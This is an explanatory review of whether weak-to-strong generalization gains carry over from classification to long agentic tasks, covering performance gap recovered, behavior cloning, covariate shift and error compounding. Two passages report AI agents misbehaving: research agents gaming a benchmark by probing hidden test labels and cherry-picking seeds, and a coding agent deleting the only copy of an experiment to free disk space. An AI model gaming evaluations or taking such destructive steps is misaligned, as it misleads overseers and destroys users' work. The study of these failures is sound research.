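# Do gains from weak supervision on classification survive in long sequential tasks?

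## Weak supervisors, strong students and tasks with many steps

A capable model trained on the flawed labels of a less capable one often becomes more accurate than the model that supplied them. Machine-learning researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization; the less capable model is the weak supervisor and the more capable one is the strong student. Nearly all the evidence comes from single predictions, such as whether a film review is positive or negative. Language models now also work as agents, carrying out tasks through a long series of actions, each of which changes what they see next. The question of whether the gain survives in that setting connects research on weak supervision with research on learning to act by imitation.

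### The weak-to-strong setup

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI set out the standard design in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). To study the future problem of people supervising models more capable than themselves, they used a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

The design uses three models. The researchers first finetune a small pretrained model (train it further on one particular task) with correct labels. This model, the weak supervisor, then labels a new set of examples and gets some of them wrong. Next, the researchers finetune a much larger pretrained model only on the weak supervisor's labels to produce the strong student. They also finetune a second copy of the large pretrained model on correct labels to produce the strong ceiling, which shows what the large model can do on the task when the quality of supervision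 isn't holding it back. Finally, they test all three models on the same examples and score them against correct answers.

The usual summary of the result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the strong ceiling 90%, and the student 78%. The student has closed 18 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, so its PGR is 18/30 = 0.6. A student that matched the ceiling would have a PGR of 1, and a student that scored 54%, below its supervisor, would have a PGR of −0.2.

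EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiments on openly available models, points out that a student that perfectly imitates its supervisor, including its mistakes, gets a PGR of exactly 0. Although the training procedure rewards perfect imitation, any gain therefore depends on the student fitting the labels imperfectly and differing from them mostly where they are wrong.

PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large the improvement is. A supervisor at 88%, a student at 89.2% and a ceiling at 90% also give 0.6, though the improvement is about one point instead of eighteen. When the supervisor is nearly as good as the ceiling, the denominator is close to zero and small measurement errors change PGR greatly. This problem was extreme on four of EleutherAI's 25 datasets, where all three models were almost perfect, and EleutherAI left those four out of its other results.

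People also could not compute PGR when overseeing a truly superior system, which is the situation that motivates the research, because they would lack the correct labels needed to train the ceiling and score the three models. Burns and colleagues also give two reasons why gains in the laboratory could overstate the gains from human supervision of superhuman models. First, a large model has probably learned a lot about how humans behave, so it may imitate human errors more easily than a small model's errors. Second, its pretraining text already contains many examples of human-level performance, which may make that level artificially easy to bring out.

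### A task with many steps

Software repair is a convenient example of a long sequential task. The agent is a language model that uses a code repository, a file editor and a command line to fix the fault described in a bug report. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example. The agent opens a file mentioned in the report, notices a wrong comparison operator, edits the line, runs the tests to check the change, and submits a patch. Real runs take longer. In *SWE-Master* (2026), which trained agents on this kind of work, most of the successful runs took between 20 and 60 turns.

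Imitation learning has a standard vocabulary for such tasks, which Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, lays out in textbook form. At each step the agent is in some *state*, and it chooses an *action*. In the repair task an action is one turn of the model's output, typically some reasoning followed by a command. The *policy* is the rule that links the two. It gives, for each state s, a probability π(a | s) for every available action a, and these probabilities sum to 1. The environment responds to the action, which produces the next state, and the cycle repeats. The record of one attempt is a *trajectory*:

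s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_T, a_T

A trajectory produced by running a policy is also called a rollout of that policy. The number of steps, T, is the *horizon*.

In chess, the state is the position on the board. For a language-model agent fixing a bug, the choice of state is less obvious, because the model sees only what its commands have returned, and most of the repository stays hidden. A practical solution is to treat the whole interaction so far as the state, which means the bug report, every command and every output. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, point out that the model's own earlier reasoning and commands are then part of its next input. Two agents may be looking at identical code and still be in different states, because one opened the faulty file immediately and the other opened ten irrelevant files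 first.

What counts as a step is partly a matter of convention, though the turn is the natural unit for agents. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats a chatbot's entire reply as one action, so ordinary chatbot training has a horizon of 1 and only agents have a longer one. Theorists who study text generation may instead count every token (roughly a word or part of a word) as an action, which gives a single paragraph a horizon in the hundreds.

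The horizon T is also different from the "time horizon" in reports on AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses that phrase in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* to mean the length of task at which a model succeeds with a given probability, often one half. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs, so a model might finish a two-hour task in a dozen turns or in a hundred.

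The last term is *return*. Each step may bring a reward r_t, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. To judge a policy, one takes the average return over the trajectories it produces:

J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

The repair agent receives zero reward until the end, when it gets 1 if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do, and 0 otherwise. J(π) is therefore the proportion of bugs the agent fixes. Other tasks give rewards along the way. A simulated walking robot might earn a point for each step it stays upright, so its return can be as large as T. The distinction matters for any claim about how losses grow with the horizon, since a loss of ten points is small when the maximum return is a thousand and impossible when it is one.

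### Behavior cloning as repeated classification

Behavior cloning is the simplest way to learn a policy from someone else. Researchers record the state and the action at each step as a demonstrator performs the task repeatedly. They then train a model to predict the action from the state, treating each state–action pair as a separate example. A thousand 30-turn repair runs yield 30,000 examples, each pairing the history so far with the demonstrator's next action.

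This is classification, with states as the inputs and actions as the labels. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write the most basic version as a search for the policy that disagrees with the demonstrator as seldom as possible. With n recorded trajectories, and a policy that picks one action in each state, the quantity to minimize is

(1/nT) × (number of recorded steps at which π(s) ≠ a)

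In practice researchers usually minimize the cross-entropy loss, −ln π(a | s), averaged over the same pairs. If the student gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.5, the loss at that step is about 0.7; at a probability of 0.05 it is about 3. Researchers train classifiers with the same loss. The objective has no term for whether the patch worked, and it gives a pointless directory listing at turn 4 the same weight as the decisive edit at turn 20.

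Weak-to-strong training on labels is behavior cloning of a weak demonstrator with a horizon T of 1. The state is the question, the action is the answer, and the demonstrator is whoever labelled the data. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the expected return is accuracy. All the experiments in the 2023 study fit this description, even those on chess, because Burns and colleagues scored only the first move of each puzzle's sequence of best moves. In 2025, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (Ye, Wang and colleagues) still described existing studies as focusing on simple tasks like binary classification.

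In principle, the setup extends easily to longer tasks. A weak agent attempts a set of bug-fixing tasks, and the strong student trains on its trajectories. The strong ceiling is the same large model trained on expert trajectories instead, and performance is the share of tasks each model completes. If the weak agent fixes 20% of the bugs, the student 30% and the ceiling 40%, the PGR is 0.5.

Researchers who study imitation learning call the demonstrator the "expert", which can mislead here because the mathematics does not always require expertise. The term is accurate in many experiments. Lauffer and colleagues, for instance, had the commercial model Claude 3.7 Sonnet demonstrate for a less capable student with 32 billion parameters. But Foster and colleagues state that their expert can be any policy, optimal or not, so a weak supervisor can fill the role.

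### What changes when T is greater than 1

A classifier's answer to one question doesn't affect which question comes next, but an agent's actions affect its later inputs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, observe that this breaks the assumption behind most of statistical learning that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same source. Behavior cloning teaches the student what to do in states the demonstrator reached, but in use the student faces the states it reaches itself. This mismatch is known as covariate shift. For example, if every demonstration finds the right file by the third turn, a student that has opened the wrong file must choose its fourth action without having seen an example from that state.

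Length alone does not produce this difficulty. METR makes the related point that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems should count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. Similarly, a classifier that labels a million reviews makes a million predictions at horizon 1. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only in light of what one has already tried.

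In a sequential task, the choices that could make a strong student better than its weak supervisor also take it away from the data it learned from. On a single prediction, avoiding the supervisor's mistake has no such drawback. But suppose a student debugging a program skips the supervisor's fruitless search and goes directly to the faulty function. It has made a better choice, but it is now in a state that the supervisor may seldom have reached and therefore seldom labelled.

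Success also depends on the whole trajectory, because the test suite checks only the final patch. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, labelled the steps of real agent runs as correct or incorrect, and they allow for runs that succeed despite an error because a later step offsets it. Opening the wrong file may waste only a turn, while deleting a file that has no backup may make the task fail. A student could choose good actions more often than its supervisor but complete no more tasks, if its remaining mistakes are the kind that make tasks fail. PGR may therefore differ depending on whether it is computed on the accuracy of single actions or on the share of tasks completed.

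### Supervising long tasks

This question matters in practice because people may have to supervise agents that do long tasks better than they can. Burns and colleagues imagined an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human could reliably check for safety or faithfulness to instructions. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR's November 2026 update found frontier models can already complete tasks that take a human expert about a working week, though they still fall short of people on open-ended work that calls for judgment.

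Supervision gets harder as runs get longer, even when the supervisor is competent at every individual step. The runs that Rahman and colleagues collected average 28 steps for software repair and 33 for work in a computer terminal, and the longest reach 200. People can find the first mistake in such a run (two annotators working separately agreed fairly well on where it was), but they cannot check as many runs as agents now produce. Using other models as judges has not solved the problem. The best of the six frontier models that the team tried located the first mistake in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of terminal runs.

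Checking only the result takes less work, but it misses problems in the steps that led there. In one of their examples, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The build succeeded and the run counted as solved, even though the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

People in this position will often be weak supervisors. Their demonstrations will be worse than what the agent could do unaided, and their judgments of its individual steps will be incomplete and sometimes wrong. If an agent trained on such material still outperforms its supervisors, flawed human oversight may be enough to train capable agents for long tasks. If it does not, the results from classification will have been falsely reassuring. The question is whether a strong student's gains from weak supervision on single predictions persist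 in tasks of many steps, where its own actions determine the states it meets and success depends only on the whole trajectory.

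## Why a student can beat its supervisor on single predictions

Strong students beat their weak supervisors fairly reliably on single predictions, though the gain varies widely between tasks. Theorists have proposed several explanations, but each holds only under certain conditions, which a task with many steps may not meet.

### The 2023 results

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude, so they could pair supervisors and students of very different sizes. They tried three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, which they converted to questions with two possible answers. The second was chess puzzles, where the model wrote out a move instead of choosing between two labels, though only the first move of each puzzle counted. The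 third was reward modeling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a human preferred, which developers use to train chatbots.

The students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing. On the language tasks, the PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size, and fell as the student grew for a given supervisor. Reward modeling gave the poorest results, with a PGR usually around 0.1 and almost never above 0.2.

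On the language tasks, the team improved results a lot with a small change to the training objective. They added a "confidence loss", a term that reinforces the student's own predictions even where they contradict the weak label. This raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but made smaller students slightly worse. For chess, the team had more success with a chain of models, in which the weak supervisor trains a slightly larger model, which then labels data for the next one, up to the largest. No method they tried worked on all three kinds of task.

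### Automated research on the same problem in 2026

These figures are three years old, and later work has closed almost the whole gap on one binary task. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The task was to pick the better of two chat replies, essentially the reward-modeling task that had produced poor results in 2023. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then proposed and tested their own methods, and reached 0.97 after five more days (800 hours of combined agent time, costing about $18,000).

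The 0.97 probably overstates the methods' performance somewhat. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test data also served as tuning data. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. Others worked out hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score went up. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the company disqualified entries that gamed the setup, but testing the methods on tasks they weren't developed for gives better evidence.

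The results there were mixed. The researchers applied two of the methods to judging math answers and computer code, retuning the settings but not changing the methods. The better one had a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, the latter about double what the human-tuned methods achieved. The other reached 0.75 on math but made performance worse on code. Wen and colleagues put this down to its heavy reliance on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much less accurate on code.

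They also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved accuracy by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the most effective method, while the technical account identifies it as one that had reached 0.78 on the original task. The method uses the student's initial preferences to estimate how likely each weak label is to be wrong, then corrects the labels. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct the labels much. The team suspects that a better way of eliciting them would have helped, and one trial of one method isn't conclusive. Still, a near-perfect PGR on one pair of small models is little evidence of how the same method will perform elsewhere. All these tests, like those of 2023, also consist of isolated judgments.

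### Errors the student cannot fit

Burns and colleagues suggest that weak labels mostly indicate which of the student's existing abilities the task requires. In one supporting experiment, they trained a linear classifier on the student's internal activations, using correct labels, and it averaged 72% accuracy. When they first finetuned the student on weak labels, a classifier trained the same way reached 78%, compared with 82% for a student finetuned only on correct labels. Finetuning on flawed labels had made the right answer easier to extract from the student's activations. This shows that the student has the knowledge, but explaining the gain also requires knowing why the student doesn't reproduce the supervisor's mistakes.

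The simplest answer is that it can't. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a theorem of this kind for regression, where the model predicts a number. Write error(f, g) for the average squared difference between two functions over the inputs. Then

error(student, truth) ≤ error(supervisor, truth) − error(student, supervisor)

The last term is the *misfit*, the part of the supervisor's labels that the student fails to reproduce after training. The student improves on its supervisor by at least that much.

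The proof treats each function as a point in space, with the squared distance between two points equal to the error between them. The functions the student can learn form a set that contains the truth but usually not the supervisor. Training moves the student to the point in that set nearest the supervisor. If the set is convex, meaning that any blend of two learnable functions is also learnable, the lines from the student to the supervisor and from the student to the truth meet at a right angle or wider. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which is the inequality above.

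A toy case shows what the theorem does and doesn't guarantee. Suppose there are three inputs, −1, 0 and 1, the true values are also −1, 0 and 1, and the student can fit only straight lines. A supervisor labels them −0.7, −0.6 and 1.3. Its errors are +0.3, −0.6 and +0.3, which no straight line can match. The best-fitting line is exactly the true one, so the student has no error. If another supervisor instead adds 0.3 to every value, a straight line fits the labels perfectly, so the misfit is zero and the student inherits the whole error. The student's improvement depends on whether it can express the supervisor's error, and a small consistent error may be much easier to express than a large erratic one.

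The theorem assumes that the functions the student can learn form a convex set, that this set contains the true function, and that training finds the best fit in the set. Training only the last linear layer of a network satisfies the convexity condition, but finetuning the whole network may not. If the student can only approximate the true function to within an error ε, the guarantee weakens by an amount of order √ε.

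Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to classification. The extension requires a training objective that measures the disagreement between student and supervisor in the opposite direction from the usual cross-entropy, and a student that averages many output layers (100 in some of their experiments). It does not cover ordinary finetuning of the kind Burns and colleagues used.

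Disagreement with the supervisor also limits the student's gain. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed that, in a classification setting, the student's improvement can be at most proportional to the square root of this disagreement. Training minimizes the disagreement, so a student that optimizes its objective too well cannot improve on the supervisor.

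Language models don't seem to learn all of the supervisor's errors, but lack of capacity is unlikely to be the reason. Burns and colleagues found that larger students reproduced the supervisor's errors less often than smaller ones, even though larger models can fit more. The students still copied some errors, because their agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's own accuracy, which could not happen if they agreed only where the supervisor was right. The confidence loss lowered that agreement mainly on examples the supervisor had got wrong.

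### Correct labels on neighboring inputs

A large model may be able to fit a supervisor's error and still not do so, because fitting it would make its answers to similar examples worse. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) builds a theory on this idea. In its running example, a crude supervisor labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and gives no label if the counts are equal.

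Such a rule will mark "an incredible waste of two hours" as positive. But it correctly marks a paraphrase, "a horrible waste of two hours", as negative, and a good language model represents the two sentences in nearly the same way. To copy the first mistake, the student would have to either give different labels to two inputs it can barely tell apart or get the second one wrong too.

The theory makes two demands. One is robustness: the student must usually give the same label to an input and its neighbors (here, its paraphrases). The other is *expansion*, which means that correctly and incorrectly labelled examples must be well connected. Take any sizeable group of correctly labelled reviews that the student could single out, say 40% of them. Its neighbors must include more than c × 40% of the wrongly labelled ones, where c measures how strong the expansion is. If α is the supervisor's error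 rate on a class, below one half, and the student is fully robust and fits the weak labels closely enough, then on that class

student's error ≤ (its disagreement with the weak labels) + α(1 − 3c/2)

Without expansion, c is 0 and the bound allows the two kinds of error to add up. With strong expansion, the second term becomes negative and the bound can fall below α.

Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews, using a linear classifier on top of a pretrained text representation as the student. On negative reviews they measured an expansion of about 0.85. The supervisor's error rate was 0.11, and the student's was 0.04 in the worst of five runs. On positive reviews the expansion was only 0.50, and the student's error rate was 0.35, no better than the supervisor's 0.33. A tighter version of the bound had predicted both outcomes. The student also did much better than chance on reviews that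 contained neither word, though it had trained on none of them.

To beat its supervisor, a student must already represent inputs with the same correct answer close together, so being large is not enough. Lang and colleagues point out that a classifier that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", reproduce the rule perfectly and do no better than the rule. One of the methods that Wen and colleagues' agents found uses this structure to select training data. It keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the student's representation, partly by checking whether nearby examples have the same label, and it reached a PGR of 0.75.

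### Stopping early, and the quadratic gain

A student that could eventually reproduce all of its supervisor's errors may still learn the correct part of the labels first. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this when the student was much larger than the supervisor. The student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had finished one pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at peak accuracy would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR, but finding that peak required the correct labels. Stopping when the student best fit held-out weak labels gave only about a third of the benefit.

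Theorists have studied this effect in a simplified network called a random feature model, which has one hidden layer with fixed random weights and a trainable output layer. A model with more hidden units is stronger. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained a narrow network as well as possible on the correct outputs, so that its only errors came from its limited width. They then trained a much wider network on the narrow network's outputs.

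The supervisor's output can be split into components, from broad patterns to fine detail, which the student learns at different speeds. After training time t, the student has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ψt) of a component, where ψ is large for broad patterns and small for fine detail. At t = 5, it has learned more than 99% of a component with ψ = 1 but only about 5% of one with ψ = 0.01. If the truth consists of broad patterns and the supervisor's errors lie mostly in the fine detail, then for a period the student has learned nearly all of the truth and hardly any of the errors. With unlimited training, it learns the errors too and matches the supervisor's output.

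The student's error can be much smaller than the supervisor's. Medvedev and colleagues showed that for networks with linear units it can be on the order of the *square* of the supervisor's error, and that no student in this setting can do better. For ReLU units, the standard kind, they proved an exponent of 1.49. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) raised it to 2. In one of the paper's cases, with inputs of dimension d, the supervisor's error shrinks like 1/d and the student's like 1/d². Ignoring constant factors, at d = 100 the supervisor's error is 0.01 and the student's is 0.0001.

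The result assumes that inputs are spread uniformly over a high-dimensional sphere, the student is infinitely wide, and training stops at the right time. It also assumes that the true function is a single spherical harmonic, roughly a wave pattern of one fixed complexity, and that the supervisor is wide enough to learn it. The derivation assumes without proof that the random features behave like Gaussian ones, although simulations agree closely with the formulas.

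Some of these assumptions matter more than others. When the truth mixes simple and complex patterns, the best stopping times for the two can conflict. In one such mixture, Oliveira and Paquette found that the exponent drops from 2 to 5/3, which is still a large gain. But if part of the truth is too complex for the supervisor to represent, no stopping time improves on the supervisor by more than a constant factor, even if the supervisor's overall error is small. This is because early stopping can filter out mistakes the supervisor adds, but can't recover patterns missing from its labels.

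The quadratic limit is specific to squared error in this model. Wu and Sahai analyzed a stylized classification problem in which a student with better input features than its supervisor can succeed even though the weak labels are close to random guessing. A classifier only has to put each example on the right side of a boundary, so a slight but consistent lean toward the correct answer may be enough, much as a majority vote can be right when each voter is barely better than chance.

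### Limited data

A student can also beat its supervisor without stopping training early. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) studied linear regression in which the supervisor and the student are the same kind of model, follow the same training rule and train until they fit their data completely. The supervisor learns from correct labels with added noise, and the student learns from the supervisor's predictions on m new inputs.

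From m weakly labeled examples, the student can learn at most m independent directions of the supervisor's solution, and it loses the rest. Whether this helps depends on how much of the lost part is noise. m has to be large enough that the student doesn't lose too much of the truth, but small enough that it doesn't also recover the supervisor's noise. For inputs whose variance falls off across directions according to a power law, Zeinalpour and Najafi calculated the range of m in which the student beats the supervisor. In some cases that range splits in two. When they gave the student more features than the supervisor, the student's width could become the limiting factor instead of m, and then additional weak labels did no harm.

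The gains from training on a weaker teacher's labels can eventually disappear as those labels accumulate, contrary to the usual expectation that more data is better. Large-scale experiments on language models have reportedly found the same pattern. As with early stopping, this is awkward for anyone training a student on weak labels, because finding the best amount of data would normally require correct labels.

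### Different mistakes

The explanations so far concern how the student avoids errors in the labels. It may also gain because the supervisor knows things that it doesn't. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this by measuring how similar two models' mistakes are. Simple agreement won't do as a measure, since two accurate models agree most of the time anyway. On a question with two options, two models that are each right 90% of the time and err independently will agree on 82% of examples (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Their measure therefore takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could be:

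similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models actually agree on 91% of examples, the similarity is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. The full version also accounts for each model's confidence in its answers.

Across 12 pairs of models, the student gained more on tasks where it and its supervisor were less alike. This correlation is consistent with the idea that complementary knowledge causes the gain, but doesn't prove it. It also suggests that PGR can exceed 1, since a student that combined both models' knowledge could outperform one trained on correct labels alone.

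A student can beat its supervisor only if the two models make different errors, and this condition may be getting harder to meet. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. When the student would make the same mistake as its supervisor, training on the weak label reinforces the error, and adding a confidence loss would strengthen it further.

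### A fixed distribution of inputs

In all these theories, the student's training and test inputs come from the same distribution. Charikar and colleagues draw the weakly labelled examples from a distribution P and measure the student's final error over P. Mulgund and Pabbaraju, Yao and colleagues, and both analyses of random feature networks also use one distribution throughout. Zeinalpour and Najafi draw the student's training inputs as independent samples from the test distribution.

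The work by Lang and colleagues is a partial exception, because their student has to classify reviews that the supervisor never labelled. The chat, math and code experiments also include test questions that are harder than the training data or come from different sources. But in all these cases the new inputs are fixed in advance, whatever the student predicts.

One could apply the misfit theorem to an agent by letting P be the distribution of states that the weak supervisor reaches. If the theorem's conditions held, the student would choose better actions than its supervisor on average *over those states*. But when the student acts on its own, the distribution of states it reaches can differ from P. The theorem gives no guarantee under this covariate shift.

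## From accuracy per step to success on the whole task

Suppose covariate shift were not a problem and a strong student made fewer mistakes than its weak supervisor at every step of a long task. The student would complete more tasks than its supervisor, so in one sense its gain would survive. The apparent size of the gain would still depend on the measure, because the usual measures change in different directions as tasks get longer.

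### An example with independent errors

Suppose the supervisor makes an error on 2% of steps, the student on 1% and the strong ceiling on 0.4%. If errors are independent and any error makes the whole task fail, a model with accuracy p per step completes a task of T steps with probability p^T.

| Steps (T) | Supervisor succeeds | Student succeeds | Ceiling succeeds | PGR | Student ÷ supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
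| 1 | 98% | 99% | 99.6% | 0.63 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 96% | 0.61 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 13% | 37% | 67% | 0.43 | 2.8 |
| 400 | 0.03% | 1.8% | 20% | 0.09 | 58 |

The same student recovers 0.63 of the gap on single steps but only 0.09 on tasks of 400 steps. The small difference in accuracy between student and ceiling also compounds over the steps. Once the supervisor almost never succeeds, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is roughly the student's success rate divided by the ceiling's, or (0.99/0.996)^T, where T is the number of steps. For any student less accurate than the ceiling, this ratio shrinks toward zero as T grows.

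The ratio of the student's success rate to its supervisor's rises as tasks get longer, reaching about 58 at 400 steps. But the student still fails 98% of the time at that length, so the ratio is useful only if many failed attempts are acceptable and someone can recognize the successful ones. The difference between the two success rates starts at 1 percentage point, peaks at about 25 points for tasks of around 69 steps, and is below 2 points at 400.

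One can also ask how long a task each model can manage. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the length H at which a model's success rate falls to s, under the same assumptions:

H = ln s / ln p

For s = 0.5, the supervisor reaches about 34 steps, the student 69 and the ceiling 173. Halving a small error rate roughly doubles the reachable length, so at any required success rate the student gets about twice as far as its supervisor and closes about a quarter of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

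Under the formula, a point of accuracy also extends the horizon much more when accuracy is already high. Going from 98% to 99% adds 35 steps to the 50% horizon, while going from 60% to 61% adds less than a tenth of a step. Sinha and colleagues conclude that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress look slow when the length of task a model can complete is growing quickly. In weak-to-strong experiments, too, a one-point gain on single predictions might look negligible and yet double the horizon.

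### The exact condition for beating the supervisor

In most real tasks, some errors are fatal and others hardly matter. A result called the performance difference lemma covers the general case. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, a 2026 paper on imitation learning, credits it to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002). It needs three quantities, all defined by what happens if the supervisor takes over:

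- Q_t(s, a) is the expected reward from step t onward if the agent takes action a in state s and the supervisor makes every later choice.
- V_t(s) is the expected reward from step t onward if the supervisor makes the choice at step t as well.
- A_t(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s) is the *advantage* of the action, meaning how much better or worse it is than leaving the choice to the supervisor.

The lemma states that

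J(student) − J(supervisor) = E[A₁(s₁, a₁) + A₂(s₂, a₂) + … + A_T(s_T, a_T)]

where the states and actions come from the student's own rollouts. The student beats its supervisor exactly when this sum is positive, however weak the supervisor is.

The lemma follows from comparing policies in which the student acts for the first k steps and the supervisor finishes the task. With k = 0 the expected return is the supervisor's, and with k = T it is the student's. Raising k by one gives the student one more choice, in a state the student has reached, before the supervisor takes over. This changes the expected return by the average advantage of that choice. Adding up the T changes gives the difference in expected return between the student and the supervisor.

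The independent-error example provides a check. The student reaches step t without an error with probability 0.99^(t−1). Being right one percentage point more often at that step then raises the chance of success by 0.01 × 0.98^(T−t), because the supervisor must still get the remaining T − t steps right. Runs that have already failed contribute nothing, because every action in them has an advantage of zero. Multiplying the two quantities and summing over all steps gives exactly 0.99^T − 0.98^T, the difference between the two success rates. At T = 100, the last step contributes almost three times as much as the first, even though the student is equally accurate at both.

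A classification test on the supervisor's recorded steps draws its states from the supervisor's runs instead of the student's, and it gives every disagreement the same weight. Suppose a student repairing software makes slightly better searches than its supervisor at 20 steps of each run, and each raises the chance of success by 0.001. In one run out of 20, it also deletes a file the supervisor would have kept, which lowers the chance of success by 0.8. The average change in the chance of success is 20 × 0.001 − 0.05 × 0.8 = −0.02. The student completes fewer tasks than its supervisor, even though it does better at far more steps than it does worse.

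A test that scores the student against the supervisor's own labels can't distinguish improvements from mistakes, because both count as disagreements. Correct labels solve that problem, but a good first action can still look like a mistake if it is judged by what the supervisor could do next, because the value of an action depends on who continues. Say the supervisor fixes a certain bug half the time with a simple patch. The student starts a larger rewrite that the supervisor could finish only 10% of the time, so its first action has an advantage of −0.4. If the student finishes the rewrite 90% of the time, its later actions have a total advantage of +0.8, and it gains 0.4 overall.

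### How error rates change during a run

Language models' error rate varies from step to step, and they can recover from mistakes, so neither assumption in the example holds for them. The experiments on this did not train students on weak labels, but they show how well accuracy on one step predicts success over many steps.

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge, so that only its length should make it difficult. The model receives a dictionary that links common five-letter words to numbers. At each turn it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. All but the two smallest of the seven models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best one, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If the error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% per turn, which is hard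 to reconcile with a nearly perfect first turn.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the drop didn't come from carrying old mistakes forward. To find the cause, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect the team calls *self-conditioning*. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled long, correct histories almost perfectly, but not histories full of errors.

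Self-conditioning does not affect success on tasks where any error is fatal, because success then depends only on how often the model errs when it has made no earlier errors. It lowers success on tasks where the model could still recover from a mistake, by making further errors more likely before it recovers. Errors can also compound when they lead the model into unfamiliar states.

Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not self-condition, even when every answer in their history was wrong. Reasoning also let models do many more steps within a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy, against 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps. These results come from 2025 models on a toy task, and adding a list of numbers doesn't strictly require working step by step. Still, self-conditioning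 may well be weaker in current reasoning models than the original experiments suggest.

It is less clear that removing errors from the history would help an agent. It did help in the running-total task, where the latest total is all a model needs. But on three other synthetic tasks, Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found that success fell faster with length when models saw only a shortened history. An agent's mistakes may also have changed its environment. If it has deleted a file, for example, it needs to know that it did. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the self-conditioning experiments had no environment, so they could not separate the record of an error from its consequences. According to its title, erasing the record makes things worse when the consequences remain.

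Mittal's study also shows that a constant error rate can seem to fit even when accuracy falls during a run. It tested nine mostly small or older models at several task lengths. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the constant-rate curve p^T described the decline better than the alternatives. But within the longer runs, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links by calling a tool at each one. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with eight links, so a constant rate would predict about 76% with sixteen, but the actual figure was 13%. The reported rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs per setting, though sampling noise can hardly explain a gap that large.

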